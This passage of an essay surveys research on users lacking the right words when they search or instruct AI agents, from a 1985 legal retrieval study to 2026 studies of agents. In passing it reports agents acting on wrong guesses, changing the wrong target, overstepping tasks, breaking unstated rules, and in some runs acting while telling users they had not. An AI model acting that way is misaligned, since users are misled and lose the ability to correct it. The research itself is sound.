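People can also stop too early when the results look good. Blair and Maron (1985) tested this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, using just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a legal team had assembled to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The team searched them with STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing the words and combinations of words the user specified.

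The two principal defence lawyers made 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into queries, and could ask the lawyers to clarify as often as they liked. The lawyers read the results and marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. They then either asked for another search or signed a statement that they were satisfied. They had stipulated that they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, so signing meant they believed they had at least that share. Most requests took several rounds.

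Blair and Maron then estimated how much the lawyers had missed. For most requests, less than 2 percent of the collection was relevant, so a random sample would have contained hardly any relevant documents. They instead sampled parts of the collection where they expected to find more, and asked the lawyers to judge the samples without telling them where the documents came from. They did this for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check the method.

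On average, 79 percent of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, but these made up only 20 percent of all the relevant documents. Only one search in forty found the required 75 percent of the relevant documents. The true average may be below 20 percent, because the researchers did not look for missed documents in the rest of the collection.

One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. People who were critical of what had happened wrote "accident", but those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with somebody remarking that they all knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

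Blair and Maron's longest search for other names started from "trap correction". They found that some writers called the same thing the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". Its inventor, Coxwell, called it the "Roman circle method", and people who wrote about tests in another city called it the "air truck". Finding these names took more than forty hours. They stopped because they ran out of time, and had no reason to think they had found every name.

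Rewording their requests did little to help the lawyers find more of the relevant documents. For the requests they revised substantially, about 30 percent of the total, they found 24 percent of the relevant documents, which was not significantly better than the average. When a lawyer took over the keyboard for five of the requests, the average share found rose from 11 to 15 percent, which was also not a significant difference.

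Narrowing was part of the problem. Many single words brought up more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added further words that a document also had to contain. A relevant document then came up only if the searcher thought of every one of those words and its author had used them all. Blair and Maron illustrate this with a query of two words. Suppose the searcher thinks of them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and they appear in a relevant document with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. If these events are independent, the chance of finding the document is:

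0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

Five words involve ten such probabilities, and even if each is 0.7, the combined chance is less than 3 percent. Each extra word made the list shorter and easier to read but also removed relevant documents that the lawyers never saw.

The result astonished the lawyers, who had had no way to notice the problem. They judged documents with almost perfect consistency when the researchers gave them the same ones twice, so they could recognise what they needed, but only among the documents they saw. A searcher who reads a page of good results learns that the query's words were useful, but cannot see what the missing words would have returned. The loop has a related weakness, because the new terms come from documents that the old terms found. The searcher may never find documents by a group of writers who use none of the same words, however often they try again.

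Salton (1986), who had earlier reported encouraging tests of automatic searching, thought STAIRS might have done better with a different method of weighting terms, but called its operations typical of systems at the time. Modern search can match words by meaning, so it would solve much of the problem with "accident". It would be less help with "Roman circle method" and "air truck", because only the people involved used those names for the device, and the only way to learn them was to read the right document.

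### When an agent does the rewording

An agent could follow the trail from "trap correction" much faster than two researchers in 1985. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents search in practice, using logs of 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. It grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions and used a language model to label how each query in a sample of the sessions differed from the one before.

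The table compares their figures with the human figures given earlier. The last column leaves out near-identical repeats, as the human figures do.

| Change to the query | People (%) | Agents (%) | Agents, without repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another facet | 51 | 37 | 55 |
| Narrowing | 29 | 22 | 32 |
| Broadening | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| Near-identical repeat | – | 32 | – |

Apart from the repeats, the two patterns are very similar, though the comparison is loose because the researchers defined the categories differently. Agents rarely broaden a query, and when they do, they narrow it again at the next step nearly half the time.

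Agents also pick up words from the text they retrieve. On average, 54 percent of the new words in a query had appeared in text the service had already returned, and the figure was 78 percent when the agent was narrowing a query. The overall average is probably too low, because Ning and colleagues counted queries with no new words as zero, which lowers the figure for repeated queries. As with people, the match does not prove that the agent took the word from that text. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents draw new terms from the conversation and earlier results, and only a small share from the model's own knowledge. A user's mismatched word can therefore easily enter the agent's first query and affect later ones.

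The repeats are the clearest sign of trouble. They made up a third of the changes in fact-seeking sessions and had risen to 43 percent by the ninth step. A repeat brought back mostly the same documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 other agent runs and found that the number of new documents in the top ten fell from ten in the first search to 7.6 in the second, and averaged 3.9 from the eighth onwards. An agent that sees little new material may have found nearly everything, or it may have run out of words to search with, as the lawyers had, and the results look much the same in both cases.

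Ning and colleagues caution that a repeat could also be a deliberate check. Their logs don't record what the users wanted or whether they got it, so we can't tell from them how often an agent's rewording succeeds. Most agents in the logs gave up or finished early. Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, and 90 percent of the rest had ten or fewer.

### Can users pick up the words from a finished report?

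When people do their own searching, the same person rewords the query and would recognise the right answer. When an agent searches for them, it reads the results, picks up new terms from them and writes a report. The user, who could have recognised the right result, sees only what the agent selected.

The user does not necessarily learn fewer words. The new terms in people's queries had appeared more often on pages they read at length than in snippets, although pages are much longer. An agent's report is more like one of those pages than a list of results. If the person with the weak wireless signal had asked an agent, a good report would have explained what repeaters do, and the person would have learned the word after one request instead of two. An agent can also write at a level slightly above the user's own vocabulary, where Eickhoff and colleagues found that people learn most.

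This depends on the agent understanding the request. Suppose the shop owner asks for a report on how to lock the top row, and the agent thinks he wants to prevent edits. He will read about protected sheets, unlocked cells and passwords, none of which will lead him to the word "freeze". A search engine would probably have shown him a page on freezing panes, but the agent has discarded that page as irrelevant, so the report leaves out the words that would have revealed the mistake.

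*Knowledge-based Conversational Search* (Vakulenko, 2019) offers some support for this view. Vakulenko built a system that took a more active part in the dialogue, so that users could explore a collection without formulating a complete query. It helped them discover items they would have had difficulty finding by asking questions, because their words did not match those in the collection. Eickhoff and colleagues had themselves warned that as search engines improved and people no longer had to hunt around, they might learn less.

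A finished report therefore probably gives users fewer chances to learn the right term when the agent has misunderstood them, and at least as many when it has understood them. None of these studies tested this directly. A researcher could test it by giving people the same problem and either a list or a report, then comparing the words they use for the problem a day later.

An agent that carries out a task may give the user even less to read. "The top row is locked," for example, gives the shop owner no new words.

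## What does an agent do when the right term is missing?

An agent told to "lock the top row" usually picks a meaning for "lock" and continues without asking. If that meaning is wrong, the agent may have successfully completed five or six steps based on it by the time it reports that the row is locked.

### How a misreading spreads

Suppose the agent has separate tools for freezing the row, protecting it and repeating it on every printed page, one for each reading of the request. A language model tends to produce whatever its training makes most likely, so if "lock" mostly appeared with protection in the spreadsheet text it learned from, it will probably choose protection. It can do so without first listing the other readings.

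Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on choices like this one, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other differed in a single detail that made it wrong to go ahead. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the safe task and refused or asked a question on the other. Where the detail was an ambiguous action, the models passed 19 to 53 percent of the pairs.

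The researchers also read some runs closely. In several, the outcome depended on how the model interpreted a verb such as "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it, or "clear", which can mean archiving notifications or deleting them. No model pointed out the other meaning in these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean save, which did no harm, but Liu and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck" because the model had not recognised that there was a choice.

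Once the agent has chosen protection, nothing in the spreadsheet gives it reason to doubt that choice. The file has a row of headings, and the protection command runs without an error. The shop owner's next instructions, to sort the orders and email the file, apply to a protected sheet. If the sort fails because the cells are locked, the agent may well remove the protection, sort the rows and restore the protection, treating the failure as a purely technical problem.

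People also guess. In the Minecraft building dialogues that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, people seldom asked about an ambiguous phrase and instead acted on an assumption. Some of the ambiguities remained until somebody had to clear them up. Language models in the same situations sometimes asked. A partner watching the build can object to a wrong guess after a block or two, but the shop owner sees only the finished file.

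The harm a guess does depends on what the agent acts on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code project. They varied how clearly each version named the action and its target, and let the agents act without asking permission. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed in 56 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main source of wrong targets. Most versions were vague by design, so an ordinary user would see fewer errors.

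The agents were barely less willing to act when the wording placed a task on a live, shared system. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that their models correctly held back on 59 percent of tasks that would have changed something and 62 percent of tasks that would only have produced a report.

Finally, the agent produces a result that looks finished. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents completed a task and whether they followed the user's rules. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions in which one kind of information was ambiguous or missing.

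| What the request left unclear | Completed (%) | Completed within the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Files and sources to use, ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Files and sources to use, missing | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Rules, ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Rules, missing | 77.5 | 0.0 |

When the request left out the rules, the agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but broke a rule in every one. Scoring them zero for this is harsh, because they could hardly obey rules that nobody had told them, and the researchers had given them access to forbidden tools. But the shop owner's agent is in the same position. The owner did not think to say that the suppliers must still be able to type in the file, and he could not tell that anything was wrong from a report that the row is locked and the emails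 are sent.

Completion rates for unclear goals are low partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. But with three of the harnesses, agents asked in only about 9 to 11 percent of the runs where something was unclear, and with the fourth, in 27 percent.

Liu and colleagues studied runs in which an agent should have held back. In 60 percent of them, the agent held back and told the user so. In 18 percent, it took no harmful action but did not explain why. In 20 percent, it delivered a wrong result without warning, and in 3 percent, it acted but told the user it had not.

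Even users who notice a problem may not trace it to their wording. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many people whose tasks stalled in OpenAI's agent Operator blamed incompatible websites, their own security settings or their own mistakes.

### What a missing term does to a research report

These experiments removed goals, targets and rules, but none isolated terminology. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) isolates it in UNDERSPEC-DR, a test for research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report on what they find.

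The study began with real questions from three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, who used an open research agent called DR Tulu in their own work for two weeks. If an answer disappointed them, they reworded the question and submitted it as a new query, because the agent could not take follow-up messages. They shared only the questions that had failed on the first attempt, so the data don't show how often questions fail.

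This gave 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37 percent lacked a precise term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

So in roughly 65 cases, someone with research training began without a term they later used. They may have learned it from the agent's first report, as the person with the weak wireless signal learned "repeater" from a shop's website, but Wen and colleagues did not trace where the new terms came from.

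To measure the effect of a missing term, the researchers took complete questions from three existing benchmarks and had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, write versions with the terms obscured, the scope removed, the preferences removed, or all three. For example, a question about "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became one about "pain relievers". Two of the researchers checked the results and corrected some of them.

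They also tested whether the rewritten questions looked natural. They put the junior researchers' final questions through the same procedure, then asked another model, GPT-4o, to tell the rewrites from the questions people had first typed. It was right 58 percent of the time in one run and 54 percent in the other, close to guessing. This is mildly reassuring, although GPT-4o may be poor at the task.

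DR Tulu, GPT-5.4 with the same search tools, and Tongyi DeepResearch then answered both the complete and the rewritten questions. Each agent could use its tools up to fifteen times per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 1 by what the complete question asked for.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Terms obscured | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
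| | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| | Tongyi | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| | Tongyi | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| | Tongyi | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

All nine averages fell when the terms were obscured, and the drops were statistically significant except for GPT-5.4 and Tongyi on ScholarQA-Bench. The sizes of the drops are approximate because only some of the questions contained terms to obscure, and the table compares all the obscured versions with a single average for complete questions.

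The rest of a question can sometimes point to a missing term, and then losing the term does little harm. One question asked how sodium hydroxide improves zeolite for cleaning biogas. When "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced the two names, DR Tulu still discussed both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Another question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When "a fungus" replaced that name, DR Tulu wrote about other fungi that make such nets and about structures inside mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

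A reader who checked an agent's citations would not notice that it had answered a different question, because the citations support its answer about as well as usual. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, for the two agents that cite their sources. Even with all three kinds of information removed, precision did not change significantly, staying at about half for DR Tulu and about 70 percent for GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that vague questions do not lead to more hallucination, but the measure covers only claims that come with a citation.

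With vaguer questions, the agents jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. Fewer of their search words came from the user's question, and in most comparisons, more were words that hadn't appeared in the question, earlier searches or any retrieved document. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents drew these words from their training. The test itself causes part of the shift, because "a fungus" is a poor search term and the agent has to replace it.

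A person who lacks the right term can read around until they find a better one. When terms were obscured, DR Tulu and Tongyi retrieved more documents they had not seen before, but the share of their new search words that came from retrieved documents did not rise, and it fell when everything was removed.

For a study of vocabulary, the main weakness is the edit. The researchers' category of terminology covered technical concepts as well as named things, but they instructed GPT-5.4 mini to replace proper nouns with "a brief generic mention". A student who doesn't know the term "hanging indent" can still describe the layout, but the edited questions drop the name without adding a description. The results therefore probably overstate the loss for someone who can describe what they mean, and they don't show whether the loss comes from a lack of words or a lack of knowledge. The edited questions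 also don't test mismatched words.

### Does the agent notice?

Wen and colleagues sorted the answers to the rewritten questions by how the agent responded to the gap:

- *Unaware*: it answers as if the question were complete.
- *Assume*: it acknowledges that something is unclear, states an assumption and answers on that basis.
- *Ask*: it asks the user instead of answering.

*AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a finer list that also includes asking while continuing the work and silently leaving out the part that depends on the missing information.

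When terms were obscured, between 80 and 97 percent of the answers on ResearchQA and ScholarQA-Bench were unaware. On DeepResearch Bench, the figure was 78 percent for Tongyi and just under half for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, which stated assumptions much more often there. No agent asked in more than 10 percent of cases on any benchmark.

In three of the four kinds of rewritten question, answers with stated assumptions lost more of their score than unaware ones. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. As Wen and colleagues point out, an agent may overlook small gaps that it can fill by guessing and remark on larger ones. The score also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. The shop owner could do so as soon as he read "I have assumed that you want to prevent edits", but the judge in the experiment could only mark the answer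 down.

A model can detect an ambiguity without mentioning it, so "unaware" may also be the wrong word for an agent that shows no sign of noticing one. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten flagged between 55 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But no model asked for clarification on more than 5 percent of them when the researchers simply asked the questions.

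The large gap between these figures overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because they also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80 percent of the ambiguous questions and 62 percent of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the figures were 68 and 63 percent, so its judgements barely distinguished the two kinds of question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them better, at 55 and 30 percent.

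Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made most of the models even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. The same may happen to an agent as it gathers material. After opening the spreadsheet and finding both a top row and a command that locks cells, it may be more likely to treat the request as clear, although it has learned nothing about what the shop owner wants.

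Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for answers that look helpful, and propose also rewarding them for asking questions. They tested older models on trivia, but Huang and colleagues found that much newer agents still seldom ask.

Coding agents behave similarly even when the user has all the right terms. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 detailed reports of software problems, telling it to keep the specific terminology and drop detail. The agents almost never asked questions about the shortened reports unless their instructions encouraged them to.

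Telling agents that asking was critical to success had very uneven effects. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 82 percent of the shortened reports and only 3 percent of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 asked questions about more than nine in ten of both, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. Llama 3.1 therefore showed no more sign than Qwen 3 Coder of noticing when information was missing.

The researchers then required the models to ask questions, which GPT-4o answered as a simulated user with access to the complete report. Every model solved more problems than with the shortened report alone, with gains of up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the score it got when given the complete report. This is a best case for the shop owner, because the simulated user could look up the answer in the correct terms.

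### Tracing an action back to the words

If agents seldom question their own reading, another program can check it before they act. She and colleagues built one, called ProvenanceGuard. Provenance is the record of where something came from, and the program looks for the words or facts that justify each action the agent proposes. Suppose the agent proposes to protect the spreadsheet. ProvenanceGuard makes three checks:

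1. *The tool.* Can this tool do what the agent is trying to do, according to its documentation? A tool that protects cells can lock a row, so it passes.
2. *The values.* Does each setting follow from the request or from an earlier result? "Row 1" follows from "the top row". The match need not be literal: a payment of $1,700 follows from a message about two months' rent at $850 a month. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
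3. *The interpretation.* Does any other action have equally good support? Freezing the panes does, so the program blocks the action, and the agent can ask the shop owner which he meant.

Call an action supported if it passes the tool and value checks. The rule is then:

allow action *a* only if *a* is supported and no different action *b* is supported

A language model does most of the checking. It does the interpretation check without seeing the agent's proposed action, so that it cannot simply find reasons to approve that action.

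She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model directly whether an action was misaligned. They used 148 recorded runs in which an agent had made a mistake, mostly because the request was underspecified. Averaged over 11 models, the direct question missed 44.3 percent of the faulty runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1 percent. On 62 runs with a broader mix of errors, the miss rates were 32.4 and 18.7 percent, respectively.

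False alarms matter as much as misses, because a program that blocked everything would miss nothing. ProvenanceGuard interrupted 14.5 percent of the runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong, compared with 10.9 percent for the direct question. With only 34 such runs, it is hard to say whether that difference is real. On 326 other runs that had gone well, ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0 percent and the direct question interrupted 31.2 percent. The checks cost about one US cent per case.

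The method judges each action against the agent's own plan, which is a weakness when a user asks to "lock the top row". If the plan repeats that phrase, both freezing and protecting the row serve it, and the interpretation check should catch the ambiguity. If the plan says "stop people editing the top row", only protection serves it, so protecting the row passes under the paper's formal definition even if the user wanted to freeze it. The paper acknowledges that a wrong plan can justify an action. The recorded runs in its experiments contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them afterwards.

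ProvenanceGuard might do better when the user leaves out a distinction. The café owner's request for a logo did not mention a file format, so nothing in it supports any format the agent sets. The value check could flag this if the checking model classifies the format as something the user should specify. But applying that standard to every setting would also stop the agent over details the café owner was happy to delegate.

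ProvenanceGuard would not have helped with the fungus. It skips actions that only gather information and cannot judge free-form text, so it would have let both the searches and the report through. Wen and colleagues suggest watching the search words instead. If more and more of them come from neither the user's question nor the documents, the agent may be filling in the subject for itself. The researchers have not yet tried this as a warning signal.

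## Is the trouble the words or the knowledge behind them?

When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a fungus with "a fungus", a research agent wrote about the wrong organisms. A real user who types "a fungus" may have forgotten the name, or may know so little about fungi that the name would mean nothing to them.

The first explanation of such failures is that users know what they want and lack only the term. The shop owner fits this explanation, because his problem is solved once he hears that spreadsheet programs call what he wants "freezing". The second explanation is that users who lack the term also lack the knowledge behind it, so the term alone would help little. The café owner could learn that designers call a file that stores shapes a vector file and still send the wrong file, because they don't know that a sign maker needs a vector file.

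An experiment that changes only the wording of requests could show whether the trouble is the words or the knowledge behind them. If it is the words, replacing clumsy terms with standard ones should make many failed requests succeed. If it is the knowledge, the reworded requests should fail about as often as before, and only added information should help.

This is hard to test because a technical term often carries information. If a researcher adds "vector" to the café owner's request, the agent will probably produce the right file, but the researcher has made the choice for the owner. Wen and colleagues' edits removed information along with the technical terms. For example, "pain relievers" covers more drugs than "non-aspirin NSAIDs", the term it replaced. A fair test has to swap words that mean roughly the same thing.

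### Changing the words in students' prompts

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on beginning programmers. In earlier studies, both students and teachers had blamed technical vocabulary when a model wrote the wrong code.

The researchers used 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in early 2023 for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now long out of date. Each student had taken exactly one programming course. For each problem, a student saw three to five example inputs with their correct outputs and described in words a function that would produce those outputs. The model wrote the code, a program ran it on the examples, and the student could then try again or give up.

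To test wording, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 prompts, the first and last that each student wrote for each problem. Two experts marked every reference to twelve basic concepts, such as a list, a string (a piece of text) or returning a result. The researchers then substituted 65 alternative terms that students commonly use, one at a time, such as "whole numbers" for "integers". Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote code from the prompts before and after each swap.

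Replacing non-standard terms with standard ones brought no reliable gain. Across all the prompts, two swaps helped the larger model slightly, but one of them used the vague word "change" to mean converting a value from one type to another.

Writing "print" or "display" instead of "return" lowered the success rate with both models, as did writing "set" instead of "list". A function that prints a total shows it on the screen, while one that returns it passes it to the rest of the program. In Python, a set is a different kind of data from a list. The models handled most loose synonyms but not words that had another definite meaning. The shop owner's "lock" has another definite meaning too, so the result gives him little reason to expect a model to understand it.

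To test the role of information, the researchers followed 303 sequences of attempts. Experienced teachers listed the facts about the function that a prompt for each problem should convey, called "clues", and recorded which ones each prompt contained. One problem asked for a grocery bill with tax. A student explained how to multiply, add and apply the tax, but did not mention rounding. For six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49, two loaves at 3.50 each and 7 percent tax, that description gives 15.4401, but the correct answer was 15.44. The student saw the failure, added a sentence about two decimal places, and succeeded.

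Students' final prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained every clue, and 40 percent of the time when at least one was missing. Some students got stuck in cycles, where a new prompt brought back a failure they had already seen. Only 30 percent of the sequences with cycles ended in success, compared with 72 percent of the others. Most edits in these cycles only reworded what was already there and left a clue missing.

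The evidence on clues is weaker than the evidence on wording. The researchers tested wording by changing only the words, but they tested clues by comparing prompts that students had already written. They also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some of the link between clues and success comes from that choice. And 43 percent of the steps that ended in working code added no new clue, although most of these expanded or reworded an existing one, and extra detail is also information.

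Swapping words cannot test the effect of missing words, because researchers can only replace a word that is there. The concepts were also elementary ones that appear often, under many names, in any code model's training data. Nobody seems to have repeated the swaps with a 2026 model, which would presumably handle loose synonyms even better and guess more of the missing clues.

### Later studies of people who direct coding agents

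In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group of more than 900 engineering students in Auckland, who solved programming problems by chatting with GPT-4o mini in 2024. The problems were shown as diagrams of inputs and outputs, so the students had to describe them in their own words.

The researchers coded 1,286 first prompts that had failed. Depending on the problem, 63 to 94 percent did not say what type of value the function should return, and 34 to 93 percent did not adequately explain what the function should do. Fewer, 7 to 33 percent, left out the function's name.

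These figures seem to support the knowledge explanation, but the method could hardly have produced evidence for the other one. The researchers checked each prompt they coded against a list of things it should contain and for superfluous material, but they had no category for wrong words. They did not code the successful prompts, which may have left out just as much. Many of the omissions were probably harmless, because the number of omissions in a student's first prompt had little or no relation to how many messages the student went on to need.

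Most students recovered, and 887 of the 920 who tried the three easier problems solved all three. They had a button that ran the code against tests and showed when it was wrong.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) measured knowledge and skill with words separately. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to a model, without looking at the code. In Zurich, 100 students directed Claude Sonnet 4 to build small web applications. They also took a computer science test and a reasoning test, and wrote an essay.

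Success at building the applications had a correlation of 0.39 with the computer science test and 0.29 with the essay, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, these fell to 0.28 and 0.19, and the correlation with the essay was no longer statistically significant.

Knowledge of computer science predicted success somewhat better than writing skill did. But an essay tests how clearly someone can explain things, not whether they know technical terms, and a student who knows more computer science also knows more of its vocabulary. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that structured thinking or a better command of terms could explain the result, but their data can't separate the two.

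All the students had taken an introductory course, so they were not complete outsiders either. They also had help that a person with an idea for their own application would lack. In a pilot, some students had overlooked features of the sample applications they were meant to copy or extend, so the researchers added a notice listing any features a student had not tried.

The broadest evidence on people outside programming is Anthropic's *Economic Research*, which covers seven months of sessions with Claude. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same average rate as software engineers. Success rose with domain expertise (knowledge of the task's field), though the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest.

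If programming vocabulary were often decisive, the engineers should have been well ahead. The comparison is rough, because people choose their own tasks and engineers probably choose harder ones. Anthropic also counted a session as successful when the person achieved what they set out to do and there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests. By that measure, the café owner's logo might well have counted as a success on the day they approved it.

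*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one such outsider. A primary school teacher with no programming background wrote a specification for an app, had Google's tool build it, tested it and got the bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes. She was an enthusiast and already skilled with other software, so her success shows only that a non-programmer can build an app this way. Her method is still instructive because writing a specification and testing the result both depend on knowing what the app is for, which she did.

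Testing an app by using it is much easier than checking its code. According to *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood model-written code in only 32.5 percent of 160 tasks. In about a third of the tasks, they understood the description of the problem but not the code. So they will usually miss a wrong choice that doesn't show on the screen.

### What people leave out when they describe symptoms

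Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a test with higher stakes, in medicine. In their trial, led from the University of Oxford, they gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people without a model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the 94.9 percent result as a warning about benchmark scores.

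Omissions account for only part of this 60-point gap. The models named a relevant condition in about 65 to 73 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, so roughly 22 to 30 points were lost because the model did not name one. The participants' omissions must have caused much of that loss, because 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read began with only part of the information. The models' own errors may have caused some of it too. The other 30 points or more were lost when the model named a relevant condition but the participant did not put it in their answer.

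Both losses look like a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of words. The scenarios were in ordinary language, so participants could have copied out every detail, and those who left some out had misjudged what mattered. The second loss is close to a direct test of the knowledge explanation, because the model had given participants the name of the condition, usually among other suggestions, and many could not tell that it was the right one.

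The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really in pain might describe it more fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may get more details from users.

Missing details also reduce accuracy when no user is involved. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), models judged how urgently patients needed care. They were right 84.7 percent of the time when the case included objective data and 72.6 percent when it gave only symptoms. Models may also not indicate that they need more information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models stayed equally confident as the patient's account became less detailed.

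People who ask chatbots about their own symptoms worry about both what to include and how to word it. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of the 15 participants were anxious that they might leave out something important. Participants also had to judge whether their wording was good enough, and three gained confidence by describing symptoms in their usual plain language. Judging by the Oxford trial, the worry about omissions is better founded than the worry about wording.

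### Looks that people recognise but cannot name

The case that users lack the words, rather than the knowledge, is strongest for image generation. In *ID.8* (Antony and Huang, 2024), people created illustrated stories with image and sound models. One participant did not know the names of drawing styles and could only think of asking the system to "make it look like my fairy godparents", apparently meaning the cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*. Some participants asked the system's built-in chatbot for help, and it suggested terms that brought the images closer to what they wanted.

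*PromptCharm* (2024) describes the same difficulty in users who had a clear style in mind but did not know the keyword for it. Many users had this problem, so the researchers built a tool for browsing style keywords alongside example images. Participants were better at reproducing a given picture with the tool. Because that task fixes the intent in advance, it is a fairly good test of missing words, but the tool also rewrote prompts automatically, which may explain some of the gain. One participant said that at first they didn't know what the added words meant and so could not tell how to change the prompt, a problem the example pictures solved. This participant needed no deeper knowledge of art, but the terms alone would have been little use to them.

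The architects in *Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation* (2023) had the opposite problem. They had the relevant knowledge and knew the correct professional terms, but found that the terms they used every day did not produce useful images. One concluded that you had to "forget the architectural terms", and they had to learn the system's vocabulary instead. Image models have improved a great deal since 2023 and probably understand more of an architect's terms, but the case shows that people can lack the right words without lacking knowledge.

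Interface design is less clear-cut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, point out that a "modern" interface may mean any of several established styles. A "trustworthy" one might need blue colours, traditional lettering or more empty space. A client who asks for a trustworthy checkout page may reject nine designs and accept the tenth, even though no single term would have led the agent to it.

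Park and colleagues collected 907 pieces of advice and example prompts from six services that generate interfaces. They sorted what users need to specify into four levels, from the whole product down to single components such as a button, and found that choices at one level affect the others. They conclude that users don't know what to specify and also lack the vocabulary to specify it. A glossary would help with the vocabulary, but a user who has never thought about spacing will not look up the words for it.

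Some people who struggle to describe a design have not yet decided what they want. In *I Can Embrace and Avoid Vagueness Myself* (2024), one designer said they were often unsure what to say during the design process, so writing prompts felt overwhelming. Ram and colleagues would call this intent indeterminate, and giving the designer a term or a fact would not settle what they want.

### Preferences that nobody has put into words

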